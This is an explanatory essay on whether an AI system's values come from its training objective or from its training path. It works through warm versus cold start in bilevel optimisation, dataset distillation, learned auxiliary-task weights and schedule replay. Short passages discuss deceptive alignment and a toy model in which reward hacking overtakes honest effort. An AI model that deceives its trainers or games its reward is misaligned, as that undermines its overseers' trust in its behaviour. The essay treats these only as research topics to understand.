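# Is Alignment a Property of the Objective or of the Training Path?

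## What it means for alignment to lie in the objective or in the path

In *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier together with a second network that set how much each of 312 side tasks counted in the classifier's training. The classifier identified the correct bird species in 46.7% of test images. When they froze the trained second network and used it to train new classifiers from ten random seeds, average accuracy fell to 40%.

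The good result could have come from the training signal itself, from the sequence of forms the signal took while the classifier was learning, or from the fit between the signal and that particular classifier. The same question arises in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on the aims and values people intend for them. Developers give a model its values by training it. The objective is the loss or reward that training works to improve. The training path is everything else that shapes the result, including the starting weights, the order of the data, changes to the signal during training, the optimiser and the random seed. If good values come from the objective, a developer can write it down, let others inspect it and use it to train the next model. If they come from the path, training another model on the same objective may reproduce very little of them.

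A bird classifier has no values, and its accuracy measures skill. Results like this one show how training signals behave when people reuse them. Finding out whether values behave the same way requires experiments on models that have something like values.

### From objective to model

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. The objective scores that behaviour, either as a loss (lower is better) or as a reward (higher is better). Gradient descent is the usual way to improve the score. It works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

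w ← w − α∇f(w)

Here w stands for the weights, f for the loss, ∇f for its slope and α for the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a different small batch of data each time.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives rewards. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Often nobody can write down a suitable reward, so developers learn one from people's judgements. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The current policy produces short stretches of behaviour, and a person or a program says which of two stretches is better. Developers train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, to match these comparisons. They then train the policy on the reward model's scores, and the loop repeats. The standard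 assumption is that a judge prefers stretch 1 to stretch 2 with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two stretches.

Language models go through several such stages. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), an overview of how these models keep learning, lists pretraining on very large collections of text, then fine-tuning, then an alignment stage that uses human feedback. In the alignment stage, the language model is the policy. Some developers train a reward model first, while others use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a reward model. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

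All of this fits in one line:

final weights = Train(f, w₀, d, A)

The objective is f. The path includes the starting weights w₀, the order of the data d, and the optimiser A, with its step size and length of run. The random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices, usually affects training through w₀ and d. If the signal changes during training, a sequence f₁, f₂, …, fₙ replaces f, and the order of that sequence is also part of the path.

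A model with two weights shows that the objective alone may not determine how a trained model behaves. Suppose the model multiplies two input numbers by its weights a and b and adds the results, and its only training example has input (1, 1) and answer 2. Any weights with a + b = 2 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts here, so a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while a run that starts at (2, −2) ends at (3, −1). Both trained models have zero loss, but for the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 3.

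*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine et al., 2022) gives the general rule for losses of this simple quadratic shape: gradient descent settles on the solution nearest to its starting point. If there is only one solution, the starting point does not affect the result. But large networks usually have more weights than the data can determine, so many solutions are equally good.

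Their main subject is training on two levels. The inner parameters are the model's weights. The outer parameters are the quantities, such as data, loss weights or settings, that someone tunes so that the weights turn out well. After each change to the outer parameters, a warm start continues from the current weights and a cold start goes back to the initial ones. If the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and trains on the example "(1, 0) gives 2", it moves to (2, 0). When that example is replaced with "(1, 1) gives 2", a warm-started model already answers correctly, so it stays at (2, 0) and fits both examples. A cold-started model returns to (0, 0), trains only on the second example, and ends at (1, 1), where it gets the first one wrong. Joint training, in which signal and model develop together, can likewise leave the effects of earlier signals in the weights, so the final signal reflects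 only part of what the model learned.

### Three claims that come apart

"Alignment lies in the objective" can mean at least three things. The description claim is that the behaviour that scores best on the objective, across all the situations that matter, is the behaviour people would choose. This claim is only about scoring, not training. The determination claim is that the objective determines what the model becomes, so that every run that does well on it produces a model that behaves the same way, in training and outside it. The more modest sufficiency claim is that the objective produces the wanted model provided developers follow a standard procedure, such as a fresh random start, shuffled data and a common optimiser.

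The two-weight model shows that determination is not true in general. It does not refute sufficiency, since anyone who always starts at (0, 0) always gets the same result. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gives a more realistic example in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Suppose a network is trained to tell blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and the colours are then swapped. The network could have learned to go by colour or by form, but in Hubinger's account it always goes by colour. Both solutions score equally well on the objective, so the choice comes from the training procedure's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data just as well. The objective and procedure together would therefore reliably produce a colour detector, even for someone who wanted a shape detector.

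Another of Hubinger's examples separates description from the other two. Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for reaching a gold coin, which describes the aim well enough. During training the coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin around during training fixes this without changing the description.

Sufficiency can fail as well. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by an alignment research group, works through a policy that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same top reward. Each training step raises the score of an action in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The two best actions have the same advantage, so whichever is more probable gains more. If p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities,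 then

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = advantage × (p₁ − p₂)

and any early lead keeps growing. When the two start level and the policy learns from random samples, as it does in practice, luck in the first few samples decides which one wins.

The group then replaces actions with two motives that lead to equally good behaviour in training. Elsewhere, one still leads to good behaviour and the other leads to bad behaviour. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two produce identical training curves but generalise differently, because both motives earn the same reward in training. The argument shows only that this could happen, and the group presents it as an aid to intuition rather than as proof that language models behave this way.

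The same toy model also shows that the path has limited influence. Suppose honest effort succeeds on 80% of tasks while a hack collects the reward every time. A policy with a favourable start learns honest effort first, but switches to the hack with enough further training. In this model, the starting point has a permanent effect only when the solutions earn equal reward. Otherwise, it only delays the switch to the solution that earns more. *Physics of RL* reports a similar result in another toy model, where reasoning aimed at reward can start with a very low probability and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough.

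### High and low path dependence

How far we can trust sufficiency depends on path dependence, the degree to which runs with the same objective end in different models because their paths differed. Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. Under high path dependence, what a network learns early varies from run to run, persists to the end and shapes all later learning, so predicting the final model requires reasoning through the stages of training in order. Under low path dependence, runs converge regardless of the order of learning, and late training often replaces early mechanisms. One can then predict the final model from the data and a general preference, such as a preference for simple solutions.

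They illustrate this with features that a network can learn in different orders. In the simplest case of low path dependence, the network learns both A and B and ends up the same whichever comes first. In the case of high path dependence, A makes a later feature C easier to learn, B does the same for D, and C and D exclude each other, so a small early push towards A or B settles the outcome. This would matter a great deal if C went with accepting correction and D with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for ulterior reasons. Their last diagram starts the same way, but a feature E arrives late and destroys both C and D. Anyone who inspected the model halfway through training would have found a stable property and drawn the wrong conclusion about the final model.

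Training can be consistent in two ways. It is consistent over time if the model in mid-training is a good guide to the finished one, and consistent between runs if one finished model is a good guide to the next. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether a process strong in one kind of consistency must be weak in the other. In his talk, Hubinger allows for processes that have both, describes path dependence as a continuum, and leans slightly towards the low end.

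Measurements support neither extreme. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the random batching of the data. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that these models fall into two separate basins of the loss, with one group using syntax and the other using little more than shared words. This split looks very like the fork between C and D.

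The size of such effects varies with the set-up, even between similar models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. Excluding noise from the finite test set, the estimated standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

Some properties of a model hardly depend on its training path. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models go through consistent phases, including an early one in which their predictions come to track word frequency. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), changing the order of the data had little effect on overall accuracy, but one ordering improved a particular grammatical skill by about nine percentage points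 on average, though not in the largest model. But *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that the path can leave differences that only show up later. Because of the last stretch of pretraining, checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that matched on instruction following, refusal and capability after supervised fine-tuning still diverged under identical further training.

This kind of evidence can show that the path caused a difference only if the runs are repeated. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compares two orders of the last two training stages. The gap between the orders was 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread across three seeds of one order, but the paper does not conclude that order was the cause, because it compared only a single run of each.

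### The reuse test and what its failures show

When the signal is itself learned, as with a reward model or a set of loss weights, the reuse test is a more direct check. It freezes the signal and trains a newly initialised model on it. McKinney and colleagues argue that if the reward works only for the policy it was trained alongside, the method has not learned a reward function. At most it has learned a policy, and the reward helped guide training.

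The simplest form of the test trains a new learner of the same kind on the final signal, using the same algorithm. The bird classifiers failed this form. Such a failure shows that the final signal is not sufficient under that procedure, but it does not yet show that the signal misdescribes the aim. Checking that requires the new model's score on the frozen signal. If the model scores high there but does badly by the true standard, the signal rewards the wrong thing. If it scores low on both, the signal may describe the aim well but be hard to follow from a fresh start.

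Schedule replay gives a new learner the whole recorded sequence of signals. *Self-Tuning Networks* (2019) reports an example from a small language model whose dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random) changed during training. The jointly trained model reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 82.58. A new model held at the final dropout rate reached only 89.65, while one that followed the recorded schedule reached 82.87. If replay succeeds where the final signal alone failed, the result depended on the sequence of signals. If replay also fails across several seeds, the likely explanation is that the signal was responding to the state of the original learner, and a new learner is in a different state when each change arrives.

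The remaining form, transfer, hands the final signal to a different kind of learner or moves it to a different environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a reward can pass the plain test and fail here. Take a true reward r and add a shaping term:

r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula, s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, Φ is any function that assigns values to situations, and γ is the discount on the future. The addition leaves the best policy unchanged, so a method that infers rewards from an expert's behaviour cannot in general tell r from r̂. But if the learned reward depends only on the situation and the action, it has the old environment's next situation built into it, and it can favour the wrong actions once actions lead to different situations. A failure to transfer therefore suggests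 that the reward was fitted to its original environment. It is weak evidence about the training path, because a reward learned in one go with no schedule could fail in the same way. Such failures can sometimes be avoided. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that rewards can transfer when the demonstrations come from environments that differ enough in how actions take effect.

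### Two lookalikes

A reused signal can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the order of training. One is that nobody ever fitted the signal to the situations a beginner meets. McKinney and colleagues trained reward models for a simulated running robot and varied how long the original policy practised between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, with the number of comparisons held constant. More practice made the original policy better and the policies later trained on its frozen reward worse. The comparisons from the 8-million-step runs came overwhelmingly from good running. The researchers' hypothesis is that the reward model had too little to go on for clumsy movement and for the passage from clumsy to good, which is where every new policy has to begin. (They saw no such effect of practice time in their small grid-like environments.)

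If the defect is in the reward signal, adding comparisons that cover how a policy behaves early in training should fix it. The fixed reward should then train a new policy without a schedule. If a reward with full coverage still fails with new policies, true path dependence becomes the better explanation.

The other lookalike is a signal tuned to too short a stretch of training. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied methods that tune the step size of gradient descent by looking a limited number of steps ahead. With a horizon of 100 steps, these methods chose step sizes that were too small by several orders of magnitude. A small step reduces the noise in directions where the loss is steep, which lowers the loss at once, but it also slows progress in the shallow directions, and the effect of that on the loss appears only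 much later. A new model trained with such a step size does badly over a long run, and so would the original model if its training continued. Researchers can detect this problem by varying the length of training while keeping the learner the same.

The two questions can have different answers for the same signal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preferences to correct faulty rewards, then froze the corrected rewards and trained new policies on them with new seeds. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training any new policy for the same number of steps as the repair, so anyone who passes on the reward also has to pass on the length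 of training.

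## Distilled training data that works only while it is changing

Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples, in the hope that a network trained on them will do about as well as one trained on the full set. Vicol and colleagues distilled MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into a single synthetic image. A network that trained on this image while the image was still changing classified 90.8% of the real digits correctly. A new network trained on the finished image classified 12.9% correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

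### Two nested problems

Distillation is a case of bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another. The outer parameters u are the synthetic image, and the inner parameters w are the network's weights. The inner loss f(u, w) measures how badly the network fits the synthetic image. The outer loss F(u, w) measures how badly it classifies the real digits. The problem is then:

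S(u) = all weights w that minimise f(u, w)

choose u to minimise F(u, w\*), where w\* is a member of S(u)

The real digits affect only u, because the weights train on f alone. Even so, the accuracy figures show that not everything the network learns about real digits is in the synthetic image.

To improve the image, the method needs the hypergradient, the slope of the outer loss with respect to the outer parameters:

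dF/du = ∂F/∂u + (∂F/∂w\*)(dw\*/du)

The last factor is how the trained weights would shift if the image changed slightly. The method changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers F, trains the weights on the new image, and repeats. Cold start trains from the initial weights w₀ to convergence each time. Full warm start also trains to convergence, while partial warm start takes only a fixed number of steps, sometimes just one.

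Cold start tests each version of the image on an untrained network, as a later user would. But every small change to the image requires a full training run. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe this as very computationally demanding and give warm start as the usual practice. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) also attributes warm start's popularity to the large saving in inner steps.

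Warm start can also give better results for the same amount of computation. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (Sanu, Aragón and Bessa, 2026) compared warm and cold start on a test problem with a known answer, using 72 combinations of starting points and a budget of 1,500 inner steps. Warm start reached lower outer losses and came closer to the true optimum, while cold start often stalled. These researchers design mechanical structures and need only the final structure, so it doesn't matter to them if the settings that produced it would fail on a fresh design.

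They also write out what warm start does to the inner parameters. If Ψ(w; u) stands for a round of inner training that starts at w and uses signal u, the weights after round k are

wₖ = Ψ( … Ψ(Ψ(w₀; u₀); u₁) … ; uₖ)

Under cold start, the outer loss is a fixed function of u, and the search is for the single best u. Under warm start, the outer loss depends on every u used so far, so the search produces a sequence of signals, each tuned to the weights at that moment.

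### Why the weights keep what earlier signals taught

Take a linear model with squared loss, and let the signal be one example with input x and answer y. Because gradient descent settles on the nearest solution, it projects the current weights onto S(u):

w_new = w + ((y − x·w) / ‖x‖²) x

The weights move only along x. Anything they hold in directions at right angles to x stays exactly as it was.

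Suppose the model has two weights that start at (0, 0), and the real task needs both to equal 1, so that F = (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². The first signal, the example "(1, 0) gives 1", requires only w₁ = 1, so training moves the weights to (1, 0). The second signal, "(0, 1) gives 1", requires only w₂ = 1. It moves the warm-started model from (1, 0) to (1, 1), where F = 0. A new learner that gets only the second signal moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), where F = 1.

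Both models fit the second signal perfectly, so the signal alone does not determine the outer loss. Theorists have two conventions for such cases. The optimistic one assigns a signal the best outer loss of any member of S(u), which is 0 here. The pessimistic one assigns it the worst, which has no upper limit here because w₁ could be anything. The Toronto slides reject both conventions for dataset distillation. Training stops at the nearest member of S(u), which need not be the best or the worst.

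A single fixed training example could have been enough. The example "(1, 1) gives 2" takes a new learner from (0, 0) straight to (1, 1), and cold start searches for examples of this kind. Warm start doesn't push the search towards one, because the outer loss and the hypergradient are both zero once the weights reach (1, 1).

The last signal can even be worthless by itself. Suppose the signal alternates between "(0, 1) gives 1" and "(1, −1) gives 0". The second requires only that the two weights be equal. Starting from (0, 0), the weights go to (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75), and so on, approaching (1, 1), the only point that fits both examples. Each pair of signals halves the remaining distance. If a new learner gets only "(1, −1) gives 0", its weights never change because they are already equal, and its outer loss stays at 2.

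Vicol and colleagues explain their results in the same way, with a drawing of a model that cycles through four signals. Cold start projects from the origin every time, while warm start projects from one solution set to the next. With warm start, the weights can settle where the sets intersect, so the model does well on several signals at once even though it is trained on only one at a time.

In the alternating example, weights that begin somewhere other than (0, 0) also approach (1, 1) if the cycle continues for long enough. The good result therefore owes little to the fit between the signal and one particular learner. It comes from the sequence, and schedule replay would reproduce it. (Training on both examples together would also work, so in this case one could rewrite the path as an objective.)

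### Two points, then one image

The first neural network experiment used real data in two classes, arranged as concentric rings, and two synthetic training points, one for each class. A new network trained on two points only has to tell them apart, and gradient descent usually does this with a simple boundary between them. When the points and the network were trained together, however, the points moved across the plane and the network kept parts of the boundary it had formed at their earlier positions, so it learned to separate the rings. A new network trained only on the points in their final positions failed to separate the rings.

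The MNIST experiment has the same structure, with a synthetic image in place of the two points. Cold start, which searches for the best fixed image, reached 30.7% accuracy. This was better than retraining on the final warm-start image but far below joint training.

A linear classifier helps to explain why one fixed image can do so little. Such a classifier has a set of weights for each of the ten digits, and it scores a digit by multiplying the pixels by that digit's weights and adding up. If all the weights start at zero and the only training image is x, gradient descent can do nothing except add multiples of x to them. After training, the score of digit i on a new image z is

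scoreᵢ(z) = cᵢ (x·z)

where cᵢ is a constant for that digit. All ten scores are multiples of the same number. When x·z is positive, the digit with the largest c always wins, and when it is negative, the digit with the smallest c does. However cleverly someone designs x, this classifier can only ever give two different answers, which caps its accuracy at a little over 20%. If the image changes during training, the weights become a sum of contributions from many different images, and the cap disappears. The network in the experiment had somewhat more freedom than this, as its 30.7% under cold start shows, but the same reasoning suggests why a moving image could carry so much more than a fixed one.

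### Why retraining did worse than cold start

Both 30.7% and 12.9% come from networks that started fresh and saw one fixed image, so memory in the weights cannot explain the difference. The two images were tuned for different purposes. Each hypergradient measures how a change to the image would affect a network, which under cold start is one that trains on the image from w₀ and under warm start is the current network with its present weights. Late in training, the current network already recognises most digits, so the most useful image corrects the mistakes it still makes. A network that recognises no digits learns very little from that image, just as a learner at (0, 0) learns nothing from "(1, −1) gives 0".

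The new network could probably fit the final image, since a single image is easy to fit. But the final image is a poor description of the task, and joint training never required it to be a good one.

The final signal is also only one of many that joint training could have produced. Vicol and colleagues prove that when both losses are quadratic and the hypergradients are exact, the method converges to the best-scoring signal that lies nearest to the initial signal u₀. Exact hypergradients require the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss, and for a large network that is too expensive. A common substitute is a sum that stops after K steps:

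α Σⱼ (I − αH)ʲ ≈ (H + εI)⁻¹, with j running from 0 to K and ε = 1/(αK)

Here I is the identity matrix and α is a step size. Stopping early has about the same effect as adding ε to the curvature, which reduces the influence of directions in which the inner loss hardly curves. To test how this affects the signal, the researchers learned the heights of 13 synthetic points so that a curve fitted to them would pass through a single real point. Different values of K gave different sets of heights, all valid solutions. So two teams with identical inner and outer losses could publish different signals because one approximated H more closely.

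### When the memory should fade

These experiments used small models, and the argument applies only when the inner problem has more than one solution. If the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, it has exactly one minimum, so S(u) has a single member. Vicol and colleagues show that full warm start and cold start are equivalent in this case.

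A penalty on large weights is enough to bring this about. In the first worked example, the signal "(0, 1) gives 1" has no effect on w₁. If we add (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the inner loss, the penalty pulls w₁ back towards zero, and a warm-started model eventually ends where a new learner does. Each step of gradient descent multiplies w₁ by 1 − αλ, so with a step size α of 0.1 and λ of 0.01, w₁ takes about 700 steps to halve. Under partial warm start, the signal may change many times before then.

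Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, found memory of this kind in a strongly convex problem. They took 8,000 MNIST images, gave about 90% of them wrong labels, and trained a linear classifier jointly with an importance weight for each image, using correctly labelled images for the outer loss. The outcome depended on the ratio of the importance weights' step size to the classifier's. When the ratio was between 0.1 and 100, the importance weights picked out the correctly labelled images, and accuracy came close to that of a classifier trained on those images alone. At much higher ratios, the importance weights concentrated on fewer images, and in the extreme case on just one. Accuracy fell but stayed much higher than that of a classifier trained only on the one remaining image, because the classifier had learned from the other images before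 their importance weights reached zero.

The pile-up happens because each update multiplies an importance weight by an exponential factor. While the classifier barely moves, the image whose influence looks most favourable keeps gaining weight relative to the others. Ivanova and Ablin observed this in a small regression problem with two clusters of data, only one of them relevant. Between iterations 1,000 and 5,000, the importance weights correctly singled out the relevant cluster, and a model fitted with those weights would have done well. The jointly trained model lagged behind, and by the time it caught up, the weights had collapsed onto a few points. The intermediate weights would have passed the reuse test that the final weights failed.

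Slowing the outer updates prevents the collapse, and if the signal changes slowly enough, the classifier tracks the true inner solution, as it would under cold start. But in the MNIST experiment, training was about 1,000 times slower at a ratio of 0.1 than at 100. This failure is therefore partly a matter of tuning, whereas in the one-image experiment even careful cold-start training found no image that worked.

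### Warm start and overfitting

Most comparisons of the two methods are about which converges better. Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Warm-start or cold-start?*, compare how well the methods generalise when the outer parameters are training settings. The outer loss is then the model's loss on a validation set, which is data held out from ordinary training to choose the settings. They find that warm start overfits the validation set more severely than cold start and does worse on new data.

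They also derive an upper bound on the generalisation error for each method. The bound is worse for warm start, which they attribute to its closer interaction with the inner training. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so the evidence that warm start generalises worse comes mostly from the experiments. Several changes narrow the gap, notably randomly perturbing the weights at the start of each round of inner training. This fits the projection argument. If warm-started weights gradually store information about the outer loss, and so in this case about the validation set, random noise should erase some of it.

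Warm start cannot be the only cause of this overfitting. In *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026), four of the same researchers analyse an algorithm that overfits the validation set even though it resets the weights before every outer step. They trace the overfitting to hypergradients that depend on how the data was split into training and validation sets, and reduce it by averaging over several splits. So a signal can fail on new data because it fits one validation set too closely, even when its effect on new networks is reproducible.

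In ordinary training, "warm start" instead means continuing to train an existing network when more data arrive. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) found that networks trained first on half of CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs, and then on all of it generalised worse than fresh ones. Some settings closed the gap, but with them the continued networks took about as long to train as fresh ones and seemed to forget the first round. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* reports no such gap once training includes standard measures such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Neither result contradicts the distillation experiments. In the CIFAR study, the old half of the data stayed in the training set, so the final network did not have to retain what it had learned from a signal that had disappeared.

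A warm-started signal probably loses more of its effectiveness in reuse when it supplies more of what the network learns from. *SLACK* (2023) learned which augmentations to apply to CIFAR images, and compared warm start with cold start, which here meant returning to pretrained weights. Under warm start the network increasingly overfitted during the search, and a higher inner learning rate reduced this but did not eliminate it. Yet across two datasets and two network sizes, cold start was only 0.02 to 0.41 percentage points more accurate. The learned augmentations only adjusted a large set of real, labelled photographs, which constrained the weights whatever the augmentations were, whereas in the MNIST experiment the one synthetic image was the entire training set.

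## Auxiliary-task weights and training settings reused at their final values

An auxiliary task is a side task that a network trains on only because it helps with the main one. In Navon and colleagues' bird experiment, the main task was to identify which of 200 species a photograph showed, and labelling the species takes an ornithologist. The side tasks were to predict 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour of the head or the shape of the bill, which almost anyone can label. The classifier had attribute labels for every training image but species labels for only five images per species.

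Like learned augmentations, side-task weights only adjust training on real, labelled data, and reusing them hurt performance less than reusing a distilled image. New classifiers trained with frozen side-task weights still did far better than random guessing, which would identify 0.5% of the birds correctly.

### Learning how much each side task counts

A second, much smaller network g takes the main loss and the 312 side losses and returns a single number. The classifier then trains on

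training loss = ℓ_main + g(ℓ_main, ℓ₁, …, ℓ₃₁₂; φ)

The outer parameters φ are the weights of the network g, and the inner parameters W are the classifier's own weights. The output of g never falls when a loss rises, so g can be unaffected by a side task but can't reward the classifier for failing at it.

If g learned from the same images as the classifier, it could lower the training loss just by ignoring the side tasks, as happened in a small regression problem. Navon and colleagues therefore set aside a few labelled images (20 were enough) and adjust g's parameters φ to lower the main loss on those images.

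To find the hypergradient, they use the implicit function theorem. At a minimum of the training loss, the slope with respect to W is zero. When φ changes a little, the minimum moves, and the slope at the new minimum must be zero too. This condition determines how W moves. For a single side task whose weight φ starts at zero, it gives

dL/dφ = −∇L · H⁻¹∇ℓ_side

where L is the main loss on the set-aside images and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that the side task would help. This happens when a step that lowers the side loss, corrected for curvature, also lowers L. Every term depends on the classifier's present weights, so the formula measures how useful the task is to this classifier at this moment, and the answer can change as the classifier learns.

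In practice the method alternates between several steps on W and one step on φ. It never restarts W, so each round starts from weights shaped by earlier values of φ. The approach is still in use. *Deep Auxiliary Learning via Bilevel Feature Optimization for Label-Efficient Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) alternates this way, and *Less is More* (2026) poses the same two-level problem for the shares of Wikipedia, GitHub and web text in the pretraining data of large models.

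### What survived freezing

In the reuse test, accuracy fell from 46.7% to an average of 40%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points across the ten seeds. Other experiments by Navon and colleagues on the same birds show how much of the benefit was left:

| Training signal | 5 labels per species | 10 labels per species | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 35.5% | 54.8% | 75.2% |
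| All side tasks weighted equally | 41.5% | 55.4% | 70.2% |
| Auxiliary network, joint training | 47.1% | 59.0% | 74.9% |
| Auxiliary network, frozen | 40.0% | – | – |

The frozen network beat training without side tasks by 4.5 points, but it did no better than equal weights, which require no learning. The 1.5-point gap between the frozen network and equal weights means little, because the rows come from separate sets of runs. New classifiers still gained from having the attributes, but apparently not from the way of combining them that was learned in joint training.

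Another of their experiments suggests that much of the benefit of a side task requires no learned signal. In this experiment, the auxiliary network generated the labels for the side task. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, a classifier reached 50.8% accuracy without a side task, 56.1% with labels from an auxiliary network frozen at its random starting values, and 60.7% when the two networks were trained jointly.

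Navon and colleagues attribute the drop to the changing loss, since the result may depend on every form the loss took during training, not just the last. When they trained a network to divide indoor scenes into objects, the learned task weights favoured the side tasks for about the first 50 steps and the main task after that. A new network trained with only the late weights would miss the first phase.

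Poor coverage could explain the drop equally well. Because g is nonlinear, the weight it gives each side task depends on the current losses. Those losses are low late in joint training, so the final g may be badly tuned for the high losses of a new classifier, much as the reward models for the running robot were badly tuned for clumsy movement. Schedule replay would not separate the two explanations, because the early versions of g were tuned on high losses. Tuning a single g on classifiers at every stage of training would be a better test. If new classifiers then did well with that g frozen, poor coverage was the cause.

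Some of what an auxiliary network learns is about the tasks rather than the learner. In a regression problem with 100 auxiliary tasks of increasing noise, the learned weights were lower for noisier tasks. A new model could probably reuse such weights, since a task's noise is the same for every learner.

The right weights also depend on the amount of data. Equal weighting gained six points with five labels per species but lost five points with all the labels. A weighting reused on a larger dataset could therefore fail even if the training path had no effect.

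### A recorded schedule on a new network

*Self-Tuning Networks* includes the schedule replay that the bird experiment lacks. In the example from the first section, the method adjusted a small language model's dropout rate while the model trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The full comparison, measured in perplexity (lower is better), includes the best fixed rate from a fine search and two versions of that rate with variation added.

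| Dropout rate | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted during joint training | 82.58 | 79.02 |
| Recorded schedule, new network | 82.87 | 79.93 |
| Best fixed rate, 0.68 | 85.83 | 83.19 |
| 0.68 with random variation | 85.87 | 82.29 |
| 0.68 with regular variation | 85.29 | 82.15 |
| Final rate, 0.78, held fixed | 89.65 | 86.90 |

Replaying the schedule kept about nine tenths of the advantage over the best fixed rate on the validation text and nearly four fifths on the test text. Varying the rate alone achieved much less. The final rate was clearly worse than the best fixed rate, so it summarizes the schedule poorly. The reuse test fails here, but the missing part of the path is a list of numbers that can be given to a new network.

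The likely reason is that a network needs different amounts of regularisation at different stages of training. Regularisation, such as dropout, stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, which is called overfitting. A network that has learned little is in no danger of overfitting, so strong dropout mostly slows it down. Later, when the network could begin to memorise the training text, stronger dropout helps it generalise. The paper compares this with curriculum learning, in which training starts with an easier version of a problem that gradually gets harder.

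The researchers checked this with ordinary runs at fixed dropout rates. After one epoch (a full pass through the data), low dropout gave the best validation results, but by epoch 25 higher dropout did. They then built a schedule without joint training by taking the best rate at each epoch from these runs, and it beat every fixed rate. The self-tuning method also arrived at the same schedule from several starting rates. Both results suggest that the schedule reflects how this kind of network develops, not an accident of one run. A new network of the same kind passes through similar stages at similar times, so the recorded rates suit it too.

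A new network that closely matches the old one's perplexity predicts text about as well, but it may still behave differently, as the BERT models of McCoy, Min and Linzen illustrate. If the property to be reproduced were a value, a test of replay would have to measure that value directly.

### Replay on larger networks

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced another way to find schedules. The method trains many networks at once. At intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of the worst networks with those of better ones, then alters the copied settings a little.

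A toy problem in the paper has the same structure as the two-weight example in the previous section, with settings in place of training examples. One setting trains only the first weight and another trains only the second. A model trained with either setting throughout stops at a score of 0.39, while one trained with both in turn reaches the maximum of 1.2.

Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Population Based Augmentation*, applied the method to data augmentation. They trained 16 fairly small image classifiers on 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and let the method vary the probability and strength of 15 operations, such as rotating an image or inverting its colours. They discarded the classifiers and kept the resulting schedule of probabilities and strengths. All their main results come from replaying this schedule on new networks, most of them larger and trained on the full 50,000 photographs.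 For networks that trained nine times as long, they stretched the schedule. It also worked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. A large classifier called Wide-ResNet-28-10 had an error rate of 16.7% there, compared with 18.4% when the only addition to standard augmentation was Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image.

To find out what the schedule contributed, they trained the same kind of classifier on CIFAR-10 with altered versions of it:

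| Augmentation | Test error |
|---|---|
| Full schedule | 2.58% |
| Same settings in shuffled order | 2.66% |
| Last setting held fixed | 2.76% |
| All settings mixed throughout training | 2.89% |
| Cutout only | 3.08% |

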